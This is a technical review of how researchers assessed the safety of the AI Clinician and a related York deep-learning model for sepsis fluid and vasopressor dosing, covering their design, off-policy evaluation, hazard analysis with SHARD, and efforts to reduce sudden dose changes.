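# Safety assurance of the AI Clinician for sepsis treatment before clinical use

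## The AI Clinician and what a safety assessment has to show

The AI Clinician is a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. A team centred on Imperial College London built it, and *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2018) presented it. The program learned from old hospital records through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that searches for the sequence of choices with the best eventual outcome. From 2020 onwards, safety engineers at the University of York and doctors in Bradford and at Imperial examined this program and a closely related one, without treating any patient on the advice of either. They wanted to find out what evidence a hospital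 would need before a doctor could use such a recommendation at the bedside.

### Sepsis and the dosing problem

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it accounts for roughly one in five deaths worldwide. The blood vessels relax, blood pressure drops and the organs get too little blood. Doctors give fluids to refill the circulation and vasopressors such as norepinephrine to tighten the vessels.

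Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the traditional order of treatment. Doctors set a target for mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure in the arteries), usually above 65 mm Hg. They give fluids until more fluid brings no further improvement, normally at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, then give vasopressors if the shock persists. Over 40% of patients who reach septic shock die in hospital.

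Both treatments do harm in excess. Surplus fluid builds up and can damage the organs it was meant to rescue, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Nobody knows the right dose for certain. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions that decades of research have left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors, when to start them, and which blood pressure to aim for. Trials that compared blood pressure targets found no difference in mortality. Some treatments improved short-term measures, such as urine output, but led to worse survival.

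Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, point out that sepsis has neither an expert consensus on dosing nor a good simulator in which to look for the limits safely. An assessor therefore can't mark each recommendation right or wrong, and has to settle for identifying doses that almost any specialist would call dangerous.

### How the program chooses a dose

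The 2018 team developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They trained it on 80% of these admissions and used the other 20% to choose among candidate versions. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units elsewhere in the United States, using data from Philips's eRI database. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer choosing doses to help the patients survive.

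Each patient's record covers up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, which the team divided into 4-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables describe the patient, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and fluids already given. A clustering algorithm sorts these snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group is a "state" in the model. Two further states stand for death and discharge.

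There are 25 possible treatments, or "actions", each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. For both fluids and vasopressors, the lowest level is no dose, and the other four each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. The top levels have no upper limit and cover all doses above 530 mL of fluid in four hours or 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

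The team used the training records to count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. These counts make up a crude simulator of intensive care. The only reward comes at the end, and is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The Philips records lack 90-day survival, so the team used death in hospital for those patients. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A standard procedure called policy iteration starts from a random policy, works out how well it does in the simulator, improves it, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

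Two features of this design matter for safety. The model chooses each dose from the current state alone, without directly accounting for the dose four hours earlier. It also works in four-hour steps, which are long in septic shock. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose blood pressure plummets, who gets a vasopressor and who recovers, all within one step. The summary of that step may show a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor dose, and a program could learn from it that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the interval was coarse and called it a first compromise with the available data.

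The designers built in one safeguard by discarding any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so the program can recommend only what doctors did reasonably often. This guards against a failure that *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found in policies trained on similar sepsis records, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of those patients aggressively and many had died anyway, so minimal treatment, with almost no recorded outcomes, looked better. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen it no more than 5% of the time.

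### Putting a value on a policy

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Take a single state, low blood pressure and not much fluid in the circulation, with just two possible actions: no drug, or a low dose of vasopressor. Suppose that the records hold 200 such patients. Doctors gave 100 of them nothing and 70 lived; they gave the other 100 the vasopressor and 80 lived. The average reward after no drug is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. After the vasopressor it is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Numbers of this kind are Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and following the policy from then on. The learned policy simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, here the vasopressor. (The real model also multiplies the reward by 0.99 for every step that passes before it arrives, so a late death counts nearly as much as an early one.)

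Off-policy evaluation estimates how good that policy is without trying it on patients. It uses the records of patients whom doctors treated according to their own judgement. The 2018 team used a version of importance sampling, which gives each patient's record a weight. To calculate the weight, one divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would choose it at each decision point, then multiplies these ratios together. To keep the weight from dropping to zero at the first disagreement, the team let the AI policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and another action the remaining 1%.

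In the invented case, doctors pick each action half the time, so each step where the doctor agrees with the AI multiplies the record's weight by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Patient A stays in the state for two steps, gets the vasopressor both times and lives, so her record has a weight of 1.98 × 1.98, or about 3.92. Patient B gets the vasopressor, then nothing, and dies, so that record has a weight of 1.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. The weighted average of +100 and −100 is 98, although one of the two patients died.

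Such weights correct for the difference between the two policies if there are enough records and the data include every factor that influenced the doctors. Real records rarely meet these conditions. The average patient in the training data has about 14 steps, and a doctor and a program seldom agree 14 times in a row. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a commentary whose authors include three of the AI Clinician's developers, reported that for one sepsis policy, weighting reduced a cohort of 3,855 patients to an effective sample of a few dozen.

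### The 2018 result and its critics

The team built 500 versions of the model from different groupings of the training data and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. On the Philips records, its policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, but it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

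If survival is worth +100 and death −100, the headline value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8% at most, and less once discounting is included, compared with hospital mortality of 16.4% in the Philips group. A dosing policy that halved deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary in a field where, according to the 2018 paper, new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. The estimate is more believable as a hint about the direction of the effect than as a forecast of its size. The finding about matching doses is also weaker than it sounds. Patients whose treatment follows the expected pattern may be more straightforward cases, and the analysis averaged the gap between given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as perfect agreement.

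Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 versions in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation ignores hard cases, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a program that would have done something else. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug score reflects only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that their own policy does not work that way, since it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. They also objected that Jeter's group had rebuilt the system with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. That is a fair objection to the critics' most striking example, a patient whose low blood pressure went untreated for hours under the rebuilt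 program's advice, but it does less to defend the evaluation method. If a policy of treating nobody can score higher than practising doctors, for whatever reason, then a high score is weak evidence of safety.

Individual recommendations may also be less stable than the averages suggest. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler model of 100 states and repeated the clustering on the same data from different random starting points. The resulting policies matched the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

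### Why a high value does not show safety

Even a perfect estimate of value would not show whether the policy is safe, because the reward depends only on whether the patient lived. Injuries that patients survive don't lower the value at all. If a policy makes a dangerous choice for one patient in a hundred, and one in ten of those patients dies of it, overall mortality rises by 0.1 percentage points and the estimated value falls by 0.2. The middle half of the estimates for the AI policy ran from 84.3 to 87.7, so a drop of that size would be too small to detect.

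The original system also had no rule against obviously dangerous doses. Its rule about rare actions filtered by frequency, so it would not exclude a mistake that doctors made often. If they regularly left low blood pressure untreated, "no treatment" remained an option that the program could choose. The 48 variables also omit things that a doctor would see at once. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which no electronic record captures. The program might recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside could tell that the patient already had too much.

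In their 2019 reply, the developers described the system as a proof of concept, acknowledged that it might have learned some incorrect decisions, and called for prospective testing. But there was still no way to find such decisions before they affected a patient. The developers had deliberately avoided short-term rewards because focusing on blood pressure can lead to deaths, so an assessor needed another way to bring in clinical knowledge about dangerous doses.

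### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that could harm the patient if nobody controls it, such as severe low blood pressure that goes untreated. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system must or must not do to keep the hazard under control. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The use and setting matter because a program that is acceptable as a second opinion for a senior doctor may be unacceptable as an automatic pump controller. The National Health Service in England already requires safety cases for its health IT systems.

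For components that learn from data, the York group set out a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the learned component, given who uses it and what other protections exist.
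2. Safety requirements: turn these into something measurable. In a self-driving car, "identify pedestrians" becomes a limit on how far the box that the software draws around a person may exceed the person's outline.
3. Data management: specify, collect and check the data for training and testing.
4. Model learning: train a model with the requirements in view.
5. Model verification: test the model against each requirement.
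6. Model deployment: integrate it into the wider system and test it there.

Each stage adds part of the written argument in the safety case, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification finds a breach of a requirement, the team may have to retrain the model, change the data or improve the requirement.

Before AMLAS can be applied, clinicians and other experts have to identify the hazards of the whole system and the level of risk that people will accept. The guidance focuses on supervised learning, where each training example comes with a correct answer. It suggests only that reinforcement learning "may also benefit", mainly from the stages on requirements and data. Applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning, therefore meant adapting it.

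Safety assessments don't always start from hazards. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, went through AMLAS with two manufacturers of medical machine learning. Both judged safety mostly from performance figures such as detection rates, and neither explicitly derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the wider system. The sample is tiny, but anyone who treated the AI Clinician's value of 84.5 as a safety result would also be judging safety from performance.

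### Two models, often confused

The assessments concern two different models, the AI Clinician and a deep-learning system for the same task, here called the York model. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) adapted the York model from work by Raghu and colleagues (2017) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Measurements of one model can't be reported as measurements of the other. Accounts often merge the two, probably because both learned from MIMIC-III, choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and prescribe more vasopressor than doctors do.

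| | AI Clinician | York model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the patient | One of 750 groups | 47 variables that feed a neural network |
| Learning method | Policy iteration on counted transitions | Deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values |
| Reward | +100 or −100 for survival or death | +15 or −15 for survival or death, plus smaller rewards along the way for changes in organ failure and blood lactate |
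| Main hazard examined | Too much or too little of either treatment | Sudden changes in vasopressor dose |

The safety work began in York and Bradford. In February 2020 Habli and colleagues warned that a program with no memory of earlier states might recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. Jia and colleagues tested the York model for this problem later that year, with funding from Bradford Teaching Hospitals. The AMLAS guidance appeared in February 2021, and in March Jia and colleagues published a fuller study of the York model, which started with the clinical workflow and ended with a safety case.

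Imperial and York meanwhile worked together on the AI Clinician itself. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* page, the project aimed to review the regulations in Britain and the United States, define how the system should behave, and test it in settings where no patient could be harmed. In 2021 the project produced workshop papers on levels of autonomy and on the model's uncertainty. In July 2022 Festor and colleagues published their test of the AI Clinician against four unsafe dosing scenarios, along with a retrained version of the model. The team also put 40 doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit to see when they would trust or question an AI's suggestions.

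## Finding the hazards in the treatment workflow

A recommended dose can harm a patient only if someone gives it, so an assessor has to examine the staff and equipment around the program as well as the program itself. Jia and colleagues therefore began their 2021 study of the York model by drawing the clinical workflow, from the first suspicion of sepsis to the nurse at the infusion pump. They used the drawing to look for hazards, traced one hazard back to its causes, and wrote requirements for the model.

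### The doctor proposes a dose first

The workflow starts with screening, where staff suspect sepsis if the patient has an early warning score above 3 and at least one "red flag", such as a newly altered mental state. The next steps come mainly from two guides, the UK Sepsis Trust's Sepsis Six pathway and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's Hour-1 Bundle. The workflow diagram covers both the initial resuscitation and the more stable period afterwards, when patients may need fluids and vasopressors for several more days.

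The program comes in at the point where someone has to choose a dose:

1. The doctor proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor, following the hospital's normal practice.
2. The doctor sees the model's doses for the same patient.
3. The doctor decides on the final doses.
4. A nurse gives them, often adjusting the amounts at the bedside within general limits that the doctor has set.

In most healthcare advisory systems, the system recommends first and the doctor accepts or changes the recommendation. Jia and colleagues had the doctor decide first, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. If the doctor's initial dose is recorded, researchers can compare it with the final dose to see how much the advice changed the doctor's decision. Jia (2021) includes the same study in a doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine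 Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, and describes the pattern to look for, a "negative consultation", in which a doctor switches from a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the advice. Having the doctor decide first also helps ensure that an accountable doctor makes the final decision.

To count negative consultations, though, researchers have to know which decision was correct, and for most sepsis doses they don't. They could still measure how far doctors move towards the model's dose, and count moves to doses that almost any specialist would reject. For other doses, they could tell that the advice had influenced the doctor, but not whether it had helped.

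Jia and colleagues saw this order as a starting point. If trials gave people enough confidence in the model, a hospital could skip the doctor's first proposal and use it like any other advisory system. Doctors would then have no figure of their own to compare with the model's, which could make automation bias more likely. The new workflow would therefore need a new hazard analysis.

### Five guidewords, one drug

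The team searched for hazards with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). SHARD is derived from HAZOP, a chemical industry method in which engineers ask what would happen if the flow through a plant departed from the design. In SHARD, analysts follow the flow of information instead. At each step they consider five kinds of departure, and ask whether each could happen and whether it could hurt someone. The guidewords for these are "omission" (an intended action doesn't happen), "commission" (an unintended action happens), "early", "late" and "incorrect".

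Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant applied the guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors. They found six hazards, and Jia rated the severity of each on a scale from a National Health Service safety standard. The levels, in increasing severity, are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic.

| Guideword | Hazard | Severity |
|---|---|---|
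| Omission | The patient gets no vasopressor | Considerable |
| Commission | The patient gets an unnecessary vasopressor | Considerable |
| Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong vasopressor | Major/considerable |
| Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong dose | Considerable |
| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly from one administration to the next | Major/considerable |
| Late | The vasopressor is delayed | Considerable |

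"Early" has no row because researchers were still studying whether earlier vasopressors help patients by raising their blood pressure sooner.

Jia and colleagues pursued one of the six, the sudden change of dose. The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so any change in the infusion affects the patient quickly, and staff normally change it in small steps. A sharp drop can cause acute low blood pressure, a stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack. A sharp rise can cause high blood pressure, an abnormal heart rhythm, a stroke, raised pressure inside the skull or fluid in the lungs.

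This was a sensible hazard to choose because sepsis has no agreed dose of norepinephrine. Specialists who disagree about how much a patient needs may still agree that the dose should normally change gradually.

### Tracing a sudden change back to its causes

SHARD analysts work backwards from the last activity in the workflow, here the nurse giving the drug. They ask what could go wrong within that activity, and what could already be wrong with the input it receives from the previous one. They then repeat both questions for each earlier activity, back to the start.

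Suppose a patient's vasopressor dose drops sharply. The nurse may have given the dose the doctor ordered, and the doctor may have accepted the model's recommendation. The model may have recommended the drop because somebody entered a test result in the wrong units. In that case, the nurse followed the order correctly, the program did not malfunction, and an investigation of the pump would find nothing wrong.

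A fault can also change type before it reaches the patient. If the program crashes and shows no dose, that is an omission, but the doctor may wait for the recommendation, and the patient then gets the drug late.

Jia's detailed tables treat drops and rises separately and contain 21 causes. The summary in the journal paper merges the duplicates, which leaves 19:

| Part of the workflow | Possible causes of a sudden change |
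|---|---|
| Administration (1–6) | A kinked line; a pump failure; a line that has come away from the patient; a syringe or bag that contains only saline because nobody added the drug; a dose that the nurse prepared wrongly; an inappropriate adjustment by the nurse |
| Final decision (7–9) | The doctor fails to check the current dose; the doctor's own first proposal contains a sharp change and the doctor goes through with it; the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it |
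| Model design (10–14) | Too little information about the patient's condition; a coarse reward function; an unsuitable cost function; poorly tuned settings; unsuitable training data |
| Input data (15–19) | Corrupted data; data entered for the wrong patient; wrong values, for example because of a difference in units; test results for the wrong patient; incorrect test results |

Automation bias is part of cause 9, which requires the model to fail by recommending a sharp change and the doctor to fail by accepting it. The doctor therefore counts as a safeguard, but the analysis does not show how often that safeguard would work, which only experiments with doctors could measure.

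The team listed the doctor's first proposal as cause 8 and marked it "not considered". Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of the model, but a hospital would have to consider it, because doctors who know that a second opinion is coming may take less care over their own proposal.

### From causes to requirements

A model's designers can't do much about a kinked line. Jia and colleagues therefore looked at the point where the program passes its recommendation to the doctor, to separate out the causes that designers can control. The failure the designers must prevent at that point is a recommendation that contains a sharp change. Requirement R0 addresses this failure directly, and R1 to R5 address the five causes in the model's design.

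| | Requirement | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice" | The model recommends a sharp change |
| R1 | The features that describe the patient must be sufficient for controlling sudden changes in the recommended dose | 10: too little information about the patient |
| R2 | An appropriate reward function must let the model recognise the desired clinical outcome | 11: coarse reward function |
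| R3 | An appropriate cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour | 12: unsuitable cost function |
| R4 | Engineers must optimise the hyperparameters on the validation data | 13: poorly tuned settings |
| R5 | The patients in the data must meet recognised criteria for sepsis, namely Sepsis-3 | 14: unsuitable training data |

The cost function is the quantity that training minimizes. Hyperparameters are settings that the engineers choose themselves, such as the weight of a penalty, and validation data are records they set aside to compare those settings. Sepsis-3 is an international definition of sepsis, which the team applied as a suspected infection plus an organ failure score of at least 2.

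R1 to R5 tell engineers how to build the model, while R0 limits what the finished model may do. Jia and colleagues chose the features, rewards, cost function, settings and patients for their first version to meet each of R1 to R5. When they tested it, it still recommended large jumps in dose far more often than doctors had made them, so they had to change the features and the cost function.

A developer can claim to have met R1 to R5 with a model that fails R0. Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" make this easy because they don't specify what would count as a breach. R5 is more specific but covers only part of the cause it is meant to address, since a set of records can meet the Sepsis-3 definition and still come from a single hospital, as these did. Assessors therefore need evidence from a direct test of R0.

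### How close is "close to clinician practice"?

R0 doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count as sudden, whether to count patients or individual decisions, or how far the model may exceed the doctors' rate. Jia and colleagues had to choose a threshold for the test, and they eventually judged that a revised model met R0, although it made large jumps in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors had. That may be close enough, but without a limit fixed beforehand, the people who built the model could decide what was acceptable after seeing the result.

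The comparison with doctors is also imperfect, because some of the sudden changes in the records may have been mistakes, while others may have been the right response to a patient who was collapsing. A model could match the doctors' overall rate of sudden changes but make them in the wrong patients.

R0 also does not specify a time period. At the bedside, a sudden change happens within minutes, but the York model chooses a dose every four hours. Jia defended this interval as long enough for doses to change and convenient for comparison with earlier work, but accepted that no interval is "right". A nurse could spread a large increase over those four hours, so that it would not be sudden. Comparing consecutive recommendations would also miss a sharp rise and fall between two decision points.

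Safety requirements for other medical systems can lack numbers too. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that would hold patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. Some of their initial requirements had firm figures, such as a response to commands in under a second and a posture accurate to 5 mm. The requirements they added after the hazard analysis are vaguer. One requires the robot to wait for a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient moves, without specifying its length. Hazard analysis is a good way to identify what engineers should limit, but setting the limits takes clinical evidence and often a separate piece of work.

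### Fluids

The paper's analysis covers only vasopressors. Jia and colleagues wrote that analysts could analyze intravenous fluids in a similar way. The same guidewords would apply, but the hazards would differ. Too much fluid is often the sum of several doses that each looked reasonable, so an analyst who examined only one dose or one pair of doses could miss it. The two treatments also interact, so a vasopressor dose that suits a patient with enough circulating fluid may be a poor choice for one who still needs more.

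The safety work first covered fluids when it turned to the AI Clinician itself. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* credits Jia with identifying a potential safety problem while applying AMLAS to that system. Festor and colleagues then drew up the system's four dosing hazards from expert opinion and published research. That approach is quick, but it is less likely than a step-by-step review of the workflow to find a saline-filled syringe or a test result in the wrong units.

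### When nobody agrees on the intended treatment

Guidewords describe departures from an intention. In a chemical plant, the design usually specifies that intention, including what should flow through each pipe and how fast. Sepsis treatment has no such specification, so it can be unclear whether the model has departed from good treatment or improved on it.

The team omitted "early" but kept "late", although a drug can be late only in relation to some right time, which researchers were still studying. Keeping "late" is defensible because everyone agrees that a long delay in treating dangerously low blood pressure is bad. By the same reasoning, the team could have kept "early" for some extreme case, such as giving a vasopressor to a patient who has had no fluid. The York model prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do, so it may well start the drug sooner in some patients, and that would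 have been worth examining.

Jia's full tables list a needless recommendation from the model under "incorrect" rather than "commission", so the causes given for "unnecessary vasopressor" are all human, such as a nurse treating the wrong patient or a misunderstanding at shift handover. A reader who looked only at that row would conclude that the model couldn't cause the hazard, even though overprescribing is a failure particularly worth checking for in this model.

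Analysts sometimes have good reason to skip a guideword. Stefanakos and colleagues left out "early" and "late" for logical checks by the robot's software, where bad timing shows up as a wrong or missing answer. They kept both for the robot's physical actions, and many of the hazards they found involved bad timing, including movement that began too soon. In the sepsis workflow, "early" has a clear enough meaning, but whether early treatment does harm is disputed. It would have been better to record early treatment as an unresolved hazard and return to it as trials reported.

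### Another way to look for hazards

The main alternative in recent clinical work is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts draw the people and machines as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to a doctor diagnosing with help from an AI, and identifies 12 unsafe actions by the doctor or the system and 22 scenarios that could lead to those actions.

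Their main hazards include automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which a doctor dismisses good advice. The sepsis analysis has no entry for the latter. A doctor who ignores the York model falls back on ordinary practice, which limits the harm from this gap, but it still matters to a hospital that expects the model to save lives.

Hagiwara and colleagues consider STPA more explicit than SHARD about how people and AI interact. But they didn't run SHARD on the same system, and they deliberately excluded poor data and algorithm failures, which account for 10 of the 19 causes in the sepsis analysis.

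Stefanakos and colleagues used both methods on the robot. With SHARD they found mainly technical and procedural faults, and with STPA they found mistakes by radiographers and patients, including too much trust in the automation. This difference was partly a result of their decision to confine STPA to human actions, which they made to avoid repeating the SHARD results. The two studies give reasonable support for adding STPA where a doctor's response to the program is a major safeguard, as it is in the sepsis workflow, but they don't show that STPA could replace SHARD.

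### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for the full tables, one for each activity, because the summary doesn't show decisions such as the one about needless recommendations. The tables should cover fluids and the combination of fluids with vasopressors, and give a reason for every guideword the team left out.

Hazard tables should also estimate likelihood. Jia and colleagues note that risk normally combines severity with likelihood, but their tables rate only severity. The tables list both a kinked line and a coarse reward function without indicating which is more likely to hurt someone. Rough likelihood categories from experienced staff would be enough to start with.

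Who takes part in the analysis also matters. The five-person team included no nurse, although nurses give the drug, adjust the dose and appear in several of the causes. The mammography researchers consulted radiographers, engineers and lawyers, and discussed the workflow with a charity for people with spinal injuries.

Every cause needs someone responsible for it. Jia and colleagues left the five input-data causes to the user interface designers, so a hospital would have to confirm that they had accepted the job and tested the result. For R0, the assessor should ask the team for a size of change, a time interval and a maximum rate, with clinical reasons for each, and proof that it set all three before testing the model.

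## Measuring and reducing sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Jia and colleagues tested the York model for sudden changes, which they defined as changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between one four-hour step and the next. In 2,160 patients whose records were not used in training, the model recommended a change that large in 35% of patients, while doctors had made one in about 3%. The team then modified the model, which reduced the share of patients with such a recommendation to 8%.

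Large dose changes in either direction are dangerous because norepinephrine acts within minutes. Even a planned withdrawal can go wrong. Jia and colleagues cite a randomized trial in patients recovering from septic shock on two vasopressors, norepinephrine and vasopressin. Low blood pressure was more common when doctors tapered the norepinephrine first, and the investigators stopped the trial early because of the difference. Jia's team concentrated on vasopressors because fluids have a half-life of hours, so a change in fluid takes longer to affect the patient.

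### Why the model jumps

The York model's neural network produces a separate Q-value for each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the program recommends the combination with the highest Q-value. The design does not represent how close one dose is to another, and nothing in the original training discouraged large changes from the previous dose.

In a hypothetical case, the network at 8 a.m. gives "no vasopressor" a value of 9.1 and "highest dose" a value of 9.0. By noon, a slightly worse blood test has reversed the two values. This small change moves the recommendation from no vasopressor to the highest dose. A doctor would probably have started with a low dose and increased it gradually.

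Doctors also consider a patient's history. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) found that patients in the same recorded state received different vasopressor doses from doctors, and attributed the differences to the patients' histories. A program that uses only the current state has to give all those patients the same dose.

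### The test on 2,160 patients

The York model divides vasopressor doses into five levels, as the AI Clinician does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues based these levels on the highest dose each patient received in each four-hour window. Jia and colleagues then used the median of each level to represent every dose in it.

| Level | Range (micrograms/kg/min) | Median |
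|---|---|---|
| 0 | No drug | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

For comparison, specialists usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 high, and they rarely go above 1.0.

For each patient, the team found the largest change in vasopressor dose, up or down, between consecutive steps. They did this for the doctors' treatment, the original model and the modified model.

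| | Doctors | Original York model | Modified York model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a change above 0.75 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of the time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value of the policy | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The figure of 57 for doctors comes from the 2020 paper, but Jia and colleagues gave it as 60 in 2021. The earlier paper counts changes of 0.786 and the later one counts anything above 0.75, but with these five medians both rules count the same changes. The 60 may be rounded, since the later paper also gives the number of remaining patients as exactly 2,100.

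The original model recommended vasopressors about 2.5 times as often as doctors gave them, and made large jumps in dose in 13 times as many patients. Prescribing more often gives a model more chances to change the dose, but this explains only part of the difference in large jumps.

Fang and colleagues found the same problem in a different algorithm, DDPG, which can recommend any dose on a continuous scale rather than choosing from five levels. Changes above 0.75 made up 21.00% of its recommendations and 2.45% of the doctors' decisions. At a threshold of 0.9, the figures were 20.62% and 1.88%, so most of the program's large changes were very large. The pattern is the same as in the York study, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because Fang's seem to refer to doses and York's refer to patients.

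Counting the patients who had large dose changes leaves out details an assessor would want. A patient with ten large changes counts the same as a patient with one. The total combines rises and drops, although they cause different injuries, and it doesn't show how ill the patients were. Raghu and colleagues had warned against relying on their version of the model for patients with the most severe organ failure, because the records contained so few of them. These patients are the most likely to need the highest doses.

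### What the threshold misses

A move from level 0 to level 4 changes the dose by 0.786, which exceeds the threshold by 0.036. A move from level 1 to level 4 changes it by 0.746 (0.786 − 0.04), which falls short by 0.004. A patient could therefore go from a low dose to nearly 20 times as much without being counted.

The five dose levels form ten possible pairs, and only levels 0 and 4 differ by more than 0.75. In the 2021 results, changes between any other pair come under "small-medium". These include the moves from level 2 to level 4 (0.651) and from level 3 to level 4 (0.516), although each is larger than the dose that specialists call high.

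Using medians also distorts the measured changes. If a doctor starts a patient on 0.46, the real change is 0.46, but the test records 0.786 and counts it as sudden. Raising the dose from 0.08 to 1.0 is a larger change, of 0.92, but the test records 0.651 and doesn't count it as sudden.

Despite this limitation, the finding that the original model made the most extreme jump available in a third of patients still stands. The limitation matters more for the modified model, because the team trained it with a penalty at the same 0.75 threshold they used to test it. The model could lower its score by recommending a small dose first and the maximum four hours later. The 2020 paper plots each patient's largest change and describes the new recommendations as much smoother, which suggests that this was not the main effect. A second count with the threshold at 0.5 would be a better check because it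 would include every move into or out of the top level.

### Two changes to the model

The team first added a feature called "relative dose change", which compares the patient's vasopressor dose with the previous dose. They had already dropped one of Raghu and colleagues' 48 features, the number of time steps so far, reasoning that doctors don't stop treating someone because treatment has lasted a long time. The new feature brought the total back to 48.

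A change of zero could mean the patient is getting no vasopressor or a steady 0.786, so the feature is useful only if the network also has the dose itself. Jia and colleagues list the vasopressors received among the features, which should cover this. At the bedside, the feature can only describe a change that has already happened. If the training data included the dose the doctor was about to choose, the network would have part of the answer in its input, and the model would appear to match the doctors more closely than it really does. The papers' description could fit either version, so the timing needs checking.

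The team also altered the cost function, or loss. With the target written as T and the change in vasopressor dose as V, it is:

L(θ) = E[(T − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ · max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, s for the patient's state, a for the action and E for an average over the training examples.

The first term, which is standard in this kind of learning, is the squared difference between the target T and the network's own estimate. Squaring penalizes large errors more than small ones. T is the reward at this step plus the discounted Q-value of the best action at the next step. To keep training stable, that Q-value comes from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly.

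The second term, from Raghu and colleagues, penalizes Q-values above 20 or below −20. The reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, so more extreme Q-values are probably wrong.

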